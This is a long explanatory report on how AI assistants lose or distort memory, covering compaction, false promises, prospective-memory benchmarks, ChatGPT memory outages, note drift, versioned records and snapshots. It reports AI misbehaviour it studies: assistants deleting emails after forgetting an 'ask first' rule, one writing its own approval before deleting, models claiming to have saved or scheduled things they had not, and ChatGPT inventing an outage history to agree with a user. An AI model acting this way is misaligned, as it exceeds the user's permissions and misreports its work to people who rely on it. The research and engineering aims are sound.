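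The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of assistant. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. So an operator who switches to a cheaper model for summarising may cause the assistant to break its rules more often, even if the assistant's own model stays the same.

Chen also compared places to put the rule. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of operator instructions that the software kept whole. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 points when it was loaded from memory. So saving the donor rule in the memory store is not enough. If the software loads the record once and compaction then summarises it, the assistant can stop following the rule even though the record is still in the store.

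Restoring the rule word for word after each compaction added about 47 tokens each time and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Assistants with the restored rule also completed 99% of the actions it permitted, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original conversation, so the reminder did not make them needlessly cautious.

### Three ways to break a promise

A promise complicates the problem because the assistant itself has said what it will do. The charity's assistant, for example, has said that it will send a report on the first of each month. If no report arrives, there are usually three possible causes, and each needs a different repair.

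| What went wrong | How it happens | What staff find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was never stored | The assistant says it will send the report but creates no record and no scheduled job | The promise appears only in the raw history |
| The record was stored and lost | Staff restore a backup older than the promise | Another copy of the store contains the record |
| The record was kept but nothing triggered it | Nothing starts the assistant on the first, or it starts and doesn't recognise that the report is due | The record is intact and the date has passed |

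*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises that assistants had no means of keeping when they made them. An assistant that runs only when somebody writes to it may say "I'll remind you," but it cannot send a reminder at nine the next morning. The researchers collected 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time, and gave them to assistants with different tools.

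Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools. In 37.2% they promised something impossible, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it tended to decline or explain how users could do the task themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It was somewhat stricter than human annotators, and Tang and colleagues estimate that the small models' true failure rate was at least 31.5%. More than half the requests were written from templates, and those drew more false promises than requests from real users did.

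Having the right tool didn't fully solve the problem. With a scheduler available, the small models still failed in 14.8% of replies, and 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduled job were made without one. With a memory tool, the model claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved something without ever calling the tool, and a user who reads "I've saved that" has no reason to check.

The researchers tried three remedies:

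- Telling the models plainly what their software could and couldn't do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% where there were no tools, but made no difference where there was a scheduler.
- Ordering them to call the right tool or decline removed more failures. With a scheduler, however, they refused 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have met.
- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite any false promise cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, with hardly any extra refusals in the latter case.

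None of these made the models use the scheduler more reliably. A rewritten reply is more honest, but the user still has no reminder.

### Acting at the right time

An assistant can store a promise properly and still fail to act on it when it is due. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment prospective memory, and *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts one of their tests for AI assistants. The test simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step, the assistant must continue an everyday activity and decide whether any of 81 tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, and some change or are cancelled during the week. The assistant sees the clock or its messages only if it asks for them.

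The score penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong moment:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of actions the assistant took when they were due, FP is the number it took when they weren't due, and FN is the number of due actions it missed. An assistant can't score well by attempting every action at every step, because that would increase FP.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The best set-up let the assistant decide whether to receive regular nudges to check for news. It averaged 65.1% across the models, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. Forcing a nudge every half hour lowered the average to 57.8% and raised the total number of false alarms from 178 to 489. The set-up with the fewest false alarms, 134, had the assistant update a to-do list at every step.

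Tasks that carried over from one day to another were harder. On average, no set-up completed more than half of them, or more than 47.2% of the tasks whose details had changed. The to-do list did slightly worse than no list on the tasks that crossed days, though there were only seven of these. Most of the models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may score higher. The difficulty still matters for the monthly report, which the assistant has to remember through about thirty days of other work.

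Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, got better results on the same test by treating each intention as a separate record. A record has the form

m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

where id identifies the intention, g is its goal, c is the condition for acting, ω marks it as one-off or recurring, and P lists the observations that support it. The system removes a one-off intention once the assistant has acted on it, and any intention that the user has withdrawn. Recurring ones stay.

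Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.52 with no added memory and 0.76 with this system. Some of that gain may come from feedback that the system received after each simulated day. GPT-4o had no such feedback, but its score still rose from 0.48 to 0.70 with the system, compared with 0.52 with an ordinary search over past observations.

In one example, an assistant was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two retrieval-based memory systems found this intention whenever something related came up and proposed the call too early. One proposed it again after the user had cancelled it. Both systems found the right memory each time, but its relevance to the conversation didn't show whether the call was due.

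### Giving each rule and promise its own record

The remedy that follows from these experiments is to take rules and promises out of the conversation and manage them separately. For an assistant like the charity's, the procedure has six steps:

1. After every exchange, check whether the user has set a lasting rule or the assistant has promised something. Waiting until compaction is risky, because the summary may already omit it.
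2. Save each one as its own record, in the original words, with its scope, trigger, status, expiry and source.
3. For a promise, create the scheduled job first. The assistant should confirm the promise to the user only after the scheduler has accepted the job.
4. Reload the active records word for word at the start of each session and after every compaction. Leaving this to similarity search is unsafe, since "thank Mrs Hall for the cheque" may not match a rule about donors.
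5. Enforce the gravest rules in software that the model cannot override.
6. Update the status whenever the assistant keeps a promise or the user changes or withdraws a rule.

The charity's two records might look like this:

| Field | Donor rule | Monthly report |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Ask before writing to donors" | "I'll send you the report on the first of each month" |
| Scope | Every message to a donor, through any channel | The monthly report, to the director only |
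| Trigger | The assistant is about to send a message to a donor | 9 a.m. on the first of the month |
| Status | Active | Active, last sent on 1 February |
| Expiry | None; holds until the director withdraws it | None; the director reviews it each January |
| Source | The director, 12 January | The assistant, 20 January |
| Enforcement | The email tool holds the message until the director approves it | The scheduler starts the job and alerts staff if no report has gone out by noon |

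The scope field takes the most judgment. "Writing to donors" might or might not include preparing a draft, and the assistant should ask the director once instead of letting the writer guess. Expiry matters most for permissions. If the director lets the assistant write to donors without asking during the spring appeal, a record with no end date would permanently cancel the rule about asking first. In the previous section's experiment with coding chores, models readily stretched a small permission to cover something much larger.

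Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the first, second and fourth steps. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checked each user message for lasting rules and added them to a list, which the software attached to the summary after compaction. An instruction counted as a lasting rule if it would still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the material, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. With the list, a model followed the rule on 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which was close to guessing because each question offered only two answers.

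These are large gains, but the researchers measured them only on the 15 rules they inserted themselves, which were clearer than much of what real users write. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for rules about what the assistant may do, such as the donor rule. The extractor also only adds to its list, so it keeps rules that the user has withdrawn. It looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss the monthly report, which the assistant promised in its own reply.

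A second detector could check the assistant's replies for promises. The one Tang and colleagues built found promises in only 69% of the replies where human annotators saw one, so it would work better as a backup than as the main defence. Requiring a scheduled job before the assistant may promise anything is safer, because the record then doesn't depend on another model detecting the promise.

Reloading a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model obeys it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule once after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the model wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Chen found no violations after restoring the rule, but those models faced a single request, while the inbox assistant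 worked through hundreds of emails under repeated prompts to continue.

The deletion tool in that experiment had no approval check. If the software had required approval, it would have deleted nothing without it, even if the model had forgotten the rule. There should be few such checks, because people easily start approving requests out of habit. The charity could reasonably require approval for payments and messages to donors, but not to enforce a preference for short emails.

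Suppose the assistant is preparing letters for the spring appeal when its context window fills up. The summary lists twelve finished letters, with sending them as the next step. The software adds the donor record beneath the summary, so the assistant shows the letters to the director and asks before sending them. If it tries to send them without asking, the email tool compares the addresses with the donor list and holds the letters. That check may miss someone who gave for the first time yesterday and isn't on the list yet, which is one reason to keep the rule about asking first in the model's context as well.

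On 1 March the scheduler starts a new session and loads the record of the monthly report. The assistant sends the report, the email tool confirms it, and the software enters the date under status and keeps the promise active for April. If staff later restore a backup from before 20 January, the record disappears from the memory store, but the job remains in the scheduler. Staff can tell from a job without a matching record that a promise is missing and which one it was.

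## Memory losses in assistants people use

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which record they had damaged. When a consumer assistant loses memory, the user sees only a blank panel or a shortened list of chats and has to work out the rest from the company's notices. The cases below all concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. Other assistants may be no safer, but ChatGPT's failures are easier to trace because it has many users, OpenAI reports faults on a public status page, and several outside websites keep copies of those notices.

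### Saved memories in November 2025

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI announced that it was investigating missing ChatGPT memories. The date comes from *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) on IsDown, a site that copies status notices. The fault affected saved memories, the list of facts and preferences that a user can open in ChatGPT's settings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users*, apparently about the same incident, quotes a user who watched ChatGPT save a recipe and then found the whole memory panel blank. Another user with a business account found the same problem on desktop, mobile and the web.

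OpenAI first reported a partial recovery for some users. It warned that anyone who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps, and it kept working on the older memories. It then found the cause, rolled out a fix, and closed the incident with the words "All impacted services have now fully recovered." The log doesn't include the cause or the number of people affected. The recovery of services also doesn't necessarily mean that every memory came back. The older memories probably did, but those created during the incident are less certain because OpenAI didn't mention them in its closing notice.

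Press accounts from the time conflict. TechRadar found no acknowledgement on OpenAI's status page and took this as a sign that the problem wasn't widespread, while Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* cited that page's report of a partial recovery. TechRadar's reporter may have looked before OpenAI posted anything. IsDown lists the incident as "minor", which fits its effect on the service as a whole but understates the harm to anyone who lost all their saved memories.

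Both articles advised users to copy the text of their memories into a document. That preserves the content, but in 2025 users could not load the copy back in. They had to re-enter each fact separately by typing "Remember that..." before it. A memory restored this way loses its original date and source, and the assistant may word it differently. Re-entering memories while the fault continued was also risky, because OpenAI expected gaps in memories created during the incident.

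### Chat histories that went blank

On 1 December 2026, ChatGPT users found their chat histories blank. According to Kowalski's *ChatGPT Chats Went Missing in an Outage* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix within 14 minutes and had not reported any lost chats by the next morning. That is reassuring, but weaker than confirmation that none were lost. Kowalski counts it as the fourth incident affecting conversations in 29 hours.

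The blank histories are hard to match to a particular notice because OpenAI described these incidents in general terms. Its notice from earlier that day, *Elevated errors with ChatGPT conversations and Codex thread creation and resumption* (2026), mentions errors but no missing history. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) records an outage from 00:23 to 01:39 UTC, when it was still 1 December in the United States. This is probably the outage Kowalski describes, but the tracker shows OpenAI monitoring a recovery after 21 minutes, not 14.

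OpenAI had given a more worrying warning the day before, telling users in *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) that some voice conversations might fail to save to their chat history. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) shows that OpenAI reduced the general errors within 24 minutes but was still investigating the saving problem. An update two minutes later mentioned only the falling error rate. The timeline doesn't show whether any of the unsaved conversations appeared later.

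A blank chat list can fill up again once the software works, but a conversation that the software never stored may be impossible to recover. According to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), OpenAI gave a similar warning about written chats on 4 August 2026, saying that "some conversation turns may not be saved". Users could easily overlook this loss because the chat is still in the list and only an exchange inside it is missing. If the charity's director had stated the donor rule in that exchange, the raw history would not contain it.

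Most of the other incidents look like failures to display or load chats. Notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) for July, IsDown's *Outage in ChatGPT* (2025) and Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4970* (2026) cover three of them. OpenAI published the causes of two more. OpenAI (2026) traced the February 2026 disruption to a configuration change that introduced an unexpected type of data, after which repeated attempts to reconnect slowed the recovery. OpenAI (2026) attributed the July 2026 disruption to maintenance on its cloud infrastructure, which reduced the capacity of an internal service in one region, and engineers sent traffic elsewhere.

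| Date | What OpenAI reported | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | History missing from the website's sidebar for some users | About 5 hours | IsDown |
| 25 December 2025 | Trouble loading conversation history | About 6 hours | IsDown |
| 3 February 2026 | Failed logins and unavailable conversations | Just under 3 hours | OpenAI |
| 27 June 2026 | History or conversations failing to load in the Windows app | About 5½ hours | Pulsetic |
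| 19 July 2026 | Conversations failing to load or continue | About 1 hour | OpenAI |

The incident of 30 July 2025 may explain a post on OpenAI's forum titled *ChatGPT has deleted all chats from late November 2024 onward*. The user who posted it found that the most recent chat in the list dated from November 2024, and the missing chats weren't in the archive either. The user concluded that a little over eight months of chats had gone, which would place the loss around the end of July 2025, when OpenAI was repairing the sidebar. If the incident was the cause, the chats still existed and the website had failed to list them. However, nobody has confirmed the link, and a real deletion would have looked the same to the user.

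### Missing from the screen or missing from storage

A user who can't find a memory or a chat may be facing any of several problems:

- The data exists, but the app doesn't display it.
- The data exists and may even appear in the settings, but the software doesn't give it to the model.
- The software never saved the data.
- The software saved the data and later erased it.

An assistant can fail to use a saved memory even when nothing has malfunctioned. ChatGPT has separate switches for using saved memories and past chats, and turning one off leaves the assistant without that material. According to Tom's Guide, a project, which is a separate workspace within ChatGPT, can also have its own memory, so memories saved elsewhere may seem to be missing there. The assistant could therefore plan a lunch without considering a peanut allergy that is correctly listed in the settings.

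A few checks help narrow down the cause. If a chat is missing on the website but present in the phone app, the data exists and the website is at fault. If a memory is in the settings but the assistant doesn't use it, the next things to check are the switches and the project. Both articles from 2025 also suggest logging out and back in, which some users found helpful.

Data may still exist even when it is missing from every device a user checks. In November 2025 a user found the memory panel blank on three kinds of device, and OpenAI later recovered memories for at least some of the people affected. The apps may all read from the same servers, so a fault there can blank the panel on every device while the data or a backup survives. Until the data returns, only the provider can tell a user whether it still exists.

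### The June 2026 redesign

A planned change can also make memories seem to disappear. In June 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to use memories that it synthesises in the background. These form the summary mentioned in the first section, which a model keeps rewriting and which exists alongside the list of saved memories.

This makes a missing detail harder to interpret. When the saved memories vanished in November 2025, users saw an empty panel and OpenAI opened an incident. If a summary no longer includes a supplier's preferred payment address, the director might reasonably call this a memory loss, but the software may be working as designed, with no fault for an engineer to find.

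The redesign also changes what users can check. In 2025 paying subscribers could read and edit the saved memories, rank them by importance, and copy them out by hand. Users can check a list like this one entry at a time, but a summary may combine several entries in one sentence, so checking it takes more judgment. Correcting that sentence doesn't necessarily correct the saved memory or the chat behind it.

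To find out what happened to older saved memories, a user therefore needs a copy made before the change. Comparing it with the current list and summary shows which facts remain, which have been reworded and which are missing from both. The assistant might still find some of the missing facts by searching past chats. Without a copy, the user has to rely on their own recollection of what ChatGPT used to know.

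### The alleged collapse of 5 February 2025

The most dramatic claim of memory loss has much weaker evidence. In *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing months of work and includes part of a conversation with ChatGPT. After the user accuses ChatGPT of lying and tells it that the major problems began on 5 February 2025, ChatGPT replies "You're right" and writes a detailed history of that day. According to this reply, an update to the memory system silently broke thousands of long-running projects, and some people lost years of material.

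The user gave the date, and ChatGPT supplied the rest of the story. It cited user reports, "platform data" and known issues, but gave no links or figures. Nothing in the exchange suggests it could see OpenAI's internal logs, so its agreement is not evidence that the user was right. The OpenClaw agent's confession about the deleted emails had the same weakness.

Later posts in the thread turn the story into an open letter and a memo, both dated 29 March 2025. Both present the collapse as an established fact, and the memo also includes speculation about government pressure and Elon Musk. The posts add no dated record of what anyone lost on 5 February, though they can make the evidence seem to be growing.

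Other people in the thread report problems too. One has had three support requests open since the end of February. Another asks for a refund for March and April, citing lost memory settings and custom instructions among other reasons. These complaints make it plausible that some users had memory problems in early 2025, but they don't confirm the date, the faulty update or the scale. The second person also complains that ChatGPT added an invented line to the transcript of an email exchange, which is a good reason not to trust ChatGPT's account of the outage.

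Articles that repeat the story in similar words add confirmation only if they have evidence of their own, such as a notice from OpenAI, an engineer's account, or copies of several users' memory lists from before and after 5 February 2025. The thread doesn't establish that ChatGPT's memory collapsed for thousands of people that day, though the original user may well have lost something important.

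### What user reports can and can't establish

In *[Bug] ChatGPT — Global Reset Bug* (2025), a forum user describes chats disappearing and resetting from about noon UTC on 19 November 2025, and says that OpenAI's status page didn't acknowledge the fault. The post is useful evidence about one account, but the user also calls the fault system-wide, which one person can't observe.

A user who reports a memory loss may be right even if the provider has posted no notice. On 4 February 2026 the outage tracker Down Detector received more than 10,000 reports within minutes, some of them about chat history that wouldn't load. OpenAI's status page still listed everything as working at that point, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* (2026). OpenAI also calculates its availability figures across all plans, models and types of error, so a total loss for a small group would barely change them.

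Headlines can also overstate a loss. Neowin's *OpenAI ChatGPT outage sees server down worldwide, user conversation chats go missing* (2025) covers an outage in early December 2025 for which OpenAI reported only degraded performance and elevated errors. A reader could easily take "go missing" to mean deletion, when the chats may only have failed to load.

Nobody can calculate a rate of memory loss from users' complaints, because there is no way to tell from them how many people had a problem and stayed silent, or how many of those who complained had lost stored data. People are also more likely to post about losing a novel than about losing a saved preference for short emails, and those who don't notice a loss won't post at all. Users can't see what caused a loss, and OpenAI's log of the November 2025 losses doesn't include a cause.

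Users also rarely report how the losses changed what ChatGPT recommended or failed to do. They mostly describe blank panels and missing chats. The person whose panel went blank after saving a recipe might have had an allergy on the list, and ChatGPT might have ignored it in the next recipe, but the published account doesn't cover what ChatGPT did afterward. To show an effect, a user would need a dated copy of the memories and ChatGPT's answers to the same request, repeated several times before the loss, during it and after the memories came back.

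## Writing and versioning memory so that it can be rebuilt

A memory store can get worse just because a model keeps updating it, even without an outage or a bug. Many assistants revise their notes after every task or conversation by reading the existing notes together with the new material and saving a changed set. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what this routine does to notes made from good material.

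### Damage from routine updates

The main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then gave the writer correct solutions to the same puzzles, had it write down lessons, and tested GPT-5.4 again with those lessons in its context window.

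In the one-pass design, the writer saw all the solutions together and wrote its notes from the whole set. GPT-5.4 still solved all or nearly all of the puzzles. In the streaming design, the writer revised its notes after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its detailed results show that this was roughly the success rate.)

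The fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. The repeated runs are a better guide. Over ten runs on the 19 puzzles, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass notes and 55.8% with streamed notes. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. How the researchers chose the puzzles may inflate the 58.5% figure, but it can't explain the drop from the first round to the tenth.

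Stronger models also declined. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own notes as it saw fit:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Each score comes from 50 puzzles, and comparing the final score with the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the decline. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its starting point. But the researchers found a similar decline in at least one setting for each of seven published memory systems. Long prompts don't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than four percentage points.

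Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the notes go wrong. The writer sometimes groups experiences that don't belong together and draws one lesson from them. It also leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, for example, lessons about moving objects misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Finally, when the writer sees many similar cases, its notes fit those cases too closely, so the agent still solves exact repeats but fails on simple variations.

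To find out which part of the update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what the writer could do while it processed the same puzzles in the same order. Without memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% on this test.

| What the writer could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
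| Add notes only, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Nothing: the original solutions stayed in memory | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting while still allowing the writer to delete raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0%. Hiding the earlier notes helped about as much, because early mistakes no longer shaped later notes, but the writer then couldn't avoid duplicates. When the writer handled eight puzzles at a time, the notes eventually outgrew the context window. The researchers give no margin of error for the three middle rows, so small differences between them mean little.

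The original solutions probably did best because they kept each lesson with the case it came from, so the reader could judge whether it applied. Raw logs also did well in the simulated household, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks with the logs, 57.1% to 75.3% with notes from three systems, and 51.6% without memory. One exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best with notes on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated apps.

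These experiments concern lessons about solving tasks, so applying their results to a user's facts and preferences is an inference. The raw material also fit in the context window, whereas several years of a charity's conversations would not. An assistant with a long history still needs notes, but its operator can keep the original material so that the notes can be rebuilt.

### Keep the source and replace the notes

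The results suggest keeping the raw history, treating notes as replaceable, and adding new versions instead of rewriting old ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the same separation between raw history and notes. Programs may only add to the raw history, and every summary or extracted fact links to the events behind it.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent whose files only grow during normal operation. The software works out the current state by replaying them in order. Anthropic applies the idea to reorganising memory with its "dreams" feature, which reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a new copy. According to Anthropic, the feature never modifies the original store, so a developer can inspect the copy and discard it.

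An incident from April 2026 shows what can happen when a model edits the only current copy. *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), a blog post in the name of an autonomous AI agent, describes a session that was supposed to add one result to a 248-line file of project ideas but replaced the whole file with that one line. No error appeared, and the damage went unnoticed for hours, until a news-scanning script reported that the agent was tracking no ideas. The repair took about ten minutes because the file was under git, which keeps every saved version. The agent's journals, which it could only add to, were unharmed.

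Bob suggests that software should flag any save that removes more than half of a structured file. This check takes little effort and would have caught the mistake. It wouldn't catch a rewrite that drops one important sentence, so the older versions are still necessary.

Less frequent summarising also helps. In the puzzle test, average final accuracy was 59.0% when the writer updated the notes after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when the writer updated them after every puzzle. The charity's assistant could therefore summarise its conversations once a week. It needs to record rules and promises sooner than that, so they belong in the separate records described earlier and should stay out of the weekly rewrite.

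A rebuild won't reproduce the old notes word for word, because a model may summarise the same material differently each time. Operators should keep the old notes until they have compared them with the new ones. They can also use the raw history to make repairs after a change of model, which the next section covers.

### Comparing notes with the log

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes periodically correcting the assistant's working notes against a log kept by the software. The assistant can change the notes but not the log, and a separate process makes the corrections. In the paper's example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". One summary turns this into a liking for spicy food and the next into a love of very spicy food, until the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings. Comparing the notes with the log would recover the word "mild".

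The argument for regular correction is arithmetical. Suppose each rewrite adds at most ε of error. After T rewrites, the total could reach

T × ε

If the process corrects the notes after every N rewrites and leaves a remaining error of at most r, the limit becomes

N × ε + r

With one rewrite a day, the limit after a year is 365ε without correction, but weekly correction holds it to 7ε + r however long the assistant runs.

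The paper supports this claim with a proof sketch that assumes the correction step works. A model making the correction may introduce its own errors, so r could be large. The paper includes no experiment and leaves its predictions for others to test. The puzzle results support the claim indirectly, since notes made in one pass from the source did better than notes revised many times. They also suggest that the process should write fresh notes from the log instead of patching the old ones.

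The paper proposes measuring drift by comparing embeddings of the notes and the log. This could miss the most important changes, because "ask before writing to donors" and "writes to donors" may have similar embeddings even though the second drops the requirement to ask. Checking each rule and promise against its original wording would be more reliable. The log also has to be complete, because no comparison can restore an exchange the software never saved.

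### A record with versions

Structured records can change without losing their past if each change creates a new version. Suppose the charity's director told the assistant on 9 January that the grant application was due on 14 March. On 6 February the funder extends the deadline to 28 March, and the director passes this on four days later. The store then holds two versions:

| Field | Purpose | First version | Second version |
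|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Links all versions of one fact | grant-deadline, version 1 | grant-deadline, version 2 |
| Value | The fact itself | 14 March | 28 March |
| Valid from | When the value began to hold | 9 January | 6 February |
| Valid to | When it stopped holding | 6 February | Empty |
| Source | The message behind it, with its date | Director's message, 9 January | Director's message, 10 February |
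| Writer model | The model and prompt that made the record | Writer A, prompt 3 | Writer A, prompt 3 |
| Schema version | The format in which to read it | 2 | 2 |
| Checksum | A code for detecting later changes | Computed on saving | Computed on saving |

The validity dates show when each deadline was in force, not when the application is due. The "valid to" field of the first version stays empty until 10 February, when the software fills it in and creates the second version. The checksum should exclude that field, because otherwise filling it in would look like corruption.

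The source dates also help explain mistakes. On 8 February the assistant told a colleague that the application was due on 14 March. The funder had already moved the deadline, but the source field of the second version shows that the assistant didn't hear of the change until 10 February, so a reviewer can see that it had used its records properly.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with versions like these. A model extracts facts from conversations, and fixed rules decide what happens to each one. When a fact is repeated, the system adds the new source to its record. When an equally trusted source gives a new value, the system closes the old version and opens another. If a less trusted source gives a conflicting value, the system sets that value aside, where people can inspect it but the assistant never sees it. The assistant's own statements can't set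 or change a value, which would prevent the kind of error described earlier, where a memory system saved an ignored suggestion as the user's preference.

These rules depend on how sources are ranked. LEDGER ranks what a user says above what a document says, so an old guidance leaflet can't overwrite the date the director gave. But if the funder announced the extension only on its website and nobody told the assistant, the assistant would keep the wrong deadline. The charity might reasonably rank the funder's own page above the director for deadlines.

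The researchers compared LEDGER with Mem0, which overwrites old values, on questions about simulated software projects. Mem0 correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about an earlier date, and LEDGER answered 69. The two systems also differ in how they extract and find facts, so overwriting explains only part of the gap. The same model answered 74 correctly with the full history in its context window.

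Structured facts alone weren't enough for ordinary conversations. On a public set of questions about long chat histories, LEDGER answered 41.0% correctly by itself and 74.8% when it could also search the original messages. The second score matched the score with the full history, using about 1% of the text. So the raw history is useful for answering questions as well as for repairs.

### Finding the current version

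Keeping old versions creates a risk that a search will return the wrong one. Suppose the first version of the deadline reads "The grant application is due on 14 March" and the second reads "The funder has moved the closing date to 28 March". The director asks, "When is the grant application due?" The old sentence is closer to the wording of the question, so a similarity search might score it 0.91 and the new one 0.84. If the software passes only the best match to the assistant, the assistant answers with the old date.

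The remedy is to filter by date before ranking by similarity. For a question about time t, the software considers only versions for which

valid from ≤ t < valid to

and treats an empty "valid to" as the indefinite future. On 20 February only the second version passes, so its lower score doesn't matter. A question about what the deadline was on 1 February would select the first. Filtering after the search is less safe, because the few results the search returns may all be old versions, and removing them leaves nothing.

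In tests by Islam and colleagues, an ordinary search of past messages returned an outdated value for 101 of 512 questions, compared with 4 for LEDGER. Over 540 simulated days, the share of questions for which the search returned a wrong value of any kind rose from 25% to 47%, while LEDGER's stayed between 1% and 3%. The researchers designed the simulated projects and the memory system together, so both follow the same assumptions about which sources to trust. Real projects would probably be less tidy.

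The filter works only if both versions have the same identifier. If the writer files the new date under a different one, such as "spring fund closing date", the software doesn't close the old version, and both pass the filter. Searching the raw history can also bring old values back. When LEDGER always added original messages to its facts, a wrong value reached the model for 193 of the 512 questions. When it searched the messages only if it had no matching fact, this happened for 16. Accuracy was about 94% both ways, but in the first case that depended on the model using the current fact instead of the old messages.

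### What a checksum can detect

A checksum is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single letter of the data produces a different one. The software stores the checksum with the record and recomputes it when reading the record. If a disk fault or a buggy script has changed "14 March" to "14 May", the codes won't match.

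A matching checksum shows only that the record is the same as when the software saved it. If the writer confused two grants and saved 14 May, the checksum still matches, even though the date is wrong. It also matches when a record is out of date, because the text hasn't changed. In Bob's case, a checksum computed as part of the save would have matched the one-line file. A checksum stored inside a record also can't reveal that the record is missing. To detect that, the software needs a separate list of all identifiers and their checksums, called a manifest.

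*Secure agent memory and state*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, puts checking memory's integrity on every read at the fourth of five maturity levels. It recommends signed codes to detect tampering, but an ordinary checksum is enough to detect accidental changes. Checksums can also prevent one session from overwriting another's work. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* describes how a program can send the checksum of the text it last read along with its edit. If another session has changed the text since then, the update fails and the program has to read the text again.

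### Snapshots and restore drills

Versions protect individual records, but an accident can destroy the whole store along with its history. A snapshot, a copy of the store at one moment, protects against that if it is kept somewhere the same accident can't reach.

A snapshot should contain the records, the index and the settings from the same moment. The settings include the schema, the prompts, the tool definitions, and the names of the writer, reader and embedding model. *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes what goes wrong when the parts come from different moments. Each part restores without an error, but the records may name a tool that someone has since renamed, or the index may still contain conversations that are no longer in the store. The post's remedy, taken from database storage, is to pause all writing briefly and copy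 every part at once. Its examples are hypothetical, but they follow directly from how the parts depend on one another.

Operators can also leave the index out and rebuild it from the restored records if they still have the same embedding model. This takes longer but removes one possible mismatch.

How often the charity should take snapshots depends on how much new work it can tolerate losing. The most it can lose is the number of records its assistant saves per hour multiplied by the working hours between snapshots. If failures are equally likely at any time, the average loss is half of that. For example, if the assistant saves five records an hour over an eight-hour day and the charity takes one snapshot a day, it can lose at most 40 records. Re-entering them by hand, at three minutes each, would take two hours.

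| Snapshot | Most records lost | Average loss | Longest time to re-enter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 200 | 100 | 10 hours |
| Nightly | 40 | 20 | 2 hours |
| Hourly | 5 | 2 or 3 | 15 minutes |

A nightly snapshot may be enough if the software also copies each message to another location as it arrives. After a failure at four in the afternoon, the writer can recreate that day's records from the copied messages. Without them, staff would have to remember what they had told the assistant, and could easily forget a promise it had made that morning.

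The calculation assumes that somebody notices the failure immediately. Unnoticed damage is copied into every later snapshot. If the charity keeps seven nightly snapshots and finds a corrupted record twelve days after the damage occurred, every snapshot contains the error. The charity could keep each nightly snapshot for two weeks and one from each month for a year, and take an extra one before any planned change.

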